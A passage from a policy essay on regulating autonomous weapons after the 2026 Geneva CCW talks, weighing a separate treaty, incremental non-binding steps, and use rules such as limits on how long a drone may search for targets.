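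Officials could still make the Shenzhen statements useful by turning them into testable commitments, such as a promise that no autonomous weapon will attack the other side's nuclear forces, or a duty to explain an attack that a machine appears to have started by mistake. Neither would require an inspector to read targeting software. But the United States opposed a binding rule in Geneva in the same month, so the statements are poor evidence that it was ready to accept one elsewhere.

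### A treaty without the main military powers

Some campaigners have given up on consensus. The full headline of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) ends "We must take the issue elsewhere". Willing states could negotiate on their own, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. Talks as fast as those on cluster munitions would produce a binding treaty about a year sooner than the quickest CCW protocol. The mine ban took 29 months from October 1996, when Canada invited other governments to conclude a treaty, to its entry into force in March 1999. At that pace, talks starting in February 2027 would produce a binding treaty in July 2029.

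The CCW itself offers a limited alternative. Article 8 lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol, and Panama suggested exploring that option in September. A single state could then no longer prevent negotiations from starting, but it could probably still block the resulting protocol, because CCW conferences adopt protocols by consensus.

Support for moving the work out of the CCW is much smaller than the 163 votes suggest. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen divisions. South Korea, Japan and India also want to keep the work in the CCW. Some of the group of seven might lead a separate process, but several countries that voted with them would probably stay away.

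A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would not directly restrain the armed forces that are buying the most, but it could still affect them through their partners. If a European treaty member refused to let autonomous weapons operate from its bases, American commanders would have to plan around that. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to treaty members would need a compliant version, and might find it cheaper to build only that version. These effects depend on how many allies and customers join. They would be weakest in the countries near Russia that have just left the mine treaty to regain a weapon they think they need.

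A separate treaty could also harm the CCW talks, since governments that want strict rules might stop attending and leave the drafting to their opponents. Waiting until 2028 avoids that but delays a treaty by two years. States could shorten the delay by preparing a text now and opening separate talks only if the CCW fails to adopt binding rules. Reluctant governments would also have a reason to compromise, since they could otherwise lose control of the wording.

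### One comprehensive treaty or a series of steps

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty want one binding agreement that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Others would accept guidance, declarations and narrower rules, and build on them later. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the reasoning on both sides. He thinks a "ban or bust" debate hides how many options governments are considering and perhaps how much they agree on.

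The best argument for holding out for a full treaty is that a modest agreement can take the place of a serious one. Once governments have signed a declaration, ministers can say they have dealt with the problem, and diplomats move on to other subjects. Weak wording can also become the upper limit in later talks. Panama raised this concern in September, insisting that nobody should read the non-binding elements in a way that conflicts with existing legal duties. And if fielding these weapons makes limits harder to accept, the time spent on each smaller step makes a full treaty harder to get.

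The best argument for incremental steps is that they are available. Blanchard notes that even non-binding texts can influence behaviour, create a shared understanding and help prepare for later law. The Geneva talks give this some support. India said the elements agreed in 2026 build on the 2019 principles and make them more concrete, and a future treaty could adopt the definition the experts have now agreed. But the method is slow, and the talks took seven years to get from general principles to elements that are still non-binding.

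Whether states should accept a non-binding text or hold out for a full treaty depends on how much the text is worth and how likely a treaty is under each choice. As a rough illustration, suppose the treaty is worth 10 points, the text is worth 3, and states that accept the text keep a 10% chance of replacing it with the treaty later. Accepting the text is then worth 3 plus a tenth of the remaining 7, or 3.7, so holding out is better only if it gives more than a 37% chance of the treaty. But if the text changes almost nothing in practice and is worth only 1, and accepting it ends any hope of a treaty, holding out is better at any chance above 10%.

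After November 2026, a 37% chance of a treaty that includes the main powers looks too high. That favours smaller steps, provided they change what armed forces do. A text that only restates that existing law applies would achieve almost nothing, because Russia and the United States already accept that. A shared standard for reviewing software updates would be more useful, even if it were voluntary, because officials could put it straight into contracts. A modest step also doesn't rule out a stronger treaty later. The modest 1996 protocol on mines disappointed some governments so much that they began talks on a full ban within months.

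### Rules on use where possession is beyond control

Rules on how a weapon is used let armies keep it, so nobody has to count small drones or prove that an army has deleted its software. Given how such rules fared in past wars, a workable rule for autonomous weapons should require little sacrifice from an army or give it its own reasons to obey.

Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search come closest to this. Suppose targeting software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. A drone that passes 50 civilian vehicles in a ten-minute search has about a 5% chance of at least one false match. If it searches for an hour and passes 300, the chance is about 26%. Limiting the search to ten minutes would avoid most of that risk without requiring a radio link during the attack. It would also protect the army's own vehicles, so commanders have a selfish reason to follow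 the limit.

A rule that a person must approve every attack would offer more protection but put an army at a much greater disadvantage when its communications are jammed. An army might obey the rule in a counter-terrorism campaign, where communications work and a mistaken strike causes a scandal, but abandon it in a war for survival. Drafters could allow for this by requiring approval for any attack on people while letting machines select ships, missiles and radars as targets. Vehicles near a front line would be the hardest cases, because they can be valuable targets but can also carry civilians.

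Enforcement would fall mainly to each state's own armed forces. They can write the limits into their rules of engagement, record every mission, and punish commanders who exceed the limits. Such self-enforcement works reasonably well in a force with independent lawyers and a legislature that asks questions, but it offers little protection against a government that wants to break the rule. An enemy also could not see the mission records and would have no reason to trust them.

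Design requirements can make cheating somewhat easier to detect. The 1996 protocol requires mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy or disable themselves after a set period, and an enemy can test that on a captured mine. A similar rule could require every autonomous drone to have a search limit that soldiers cannot change in the field. Armies already take apart the drones they capture, so they could sometimes discover that a whole model lacked the limit.
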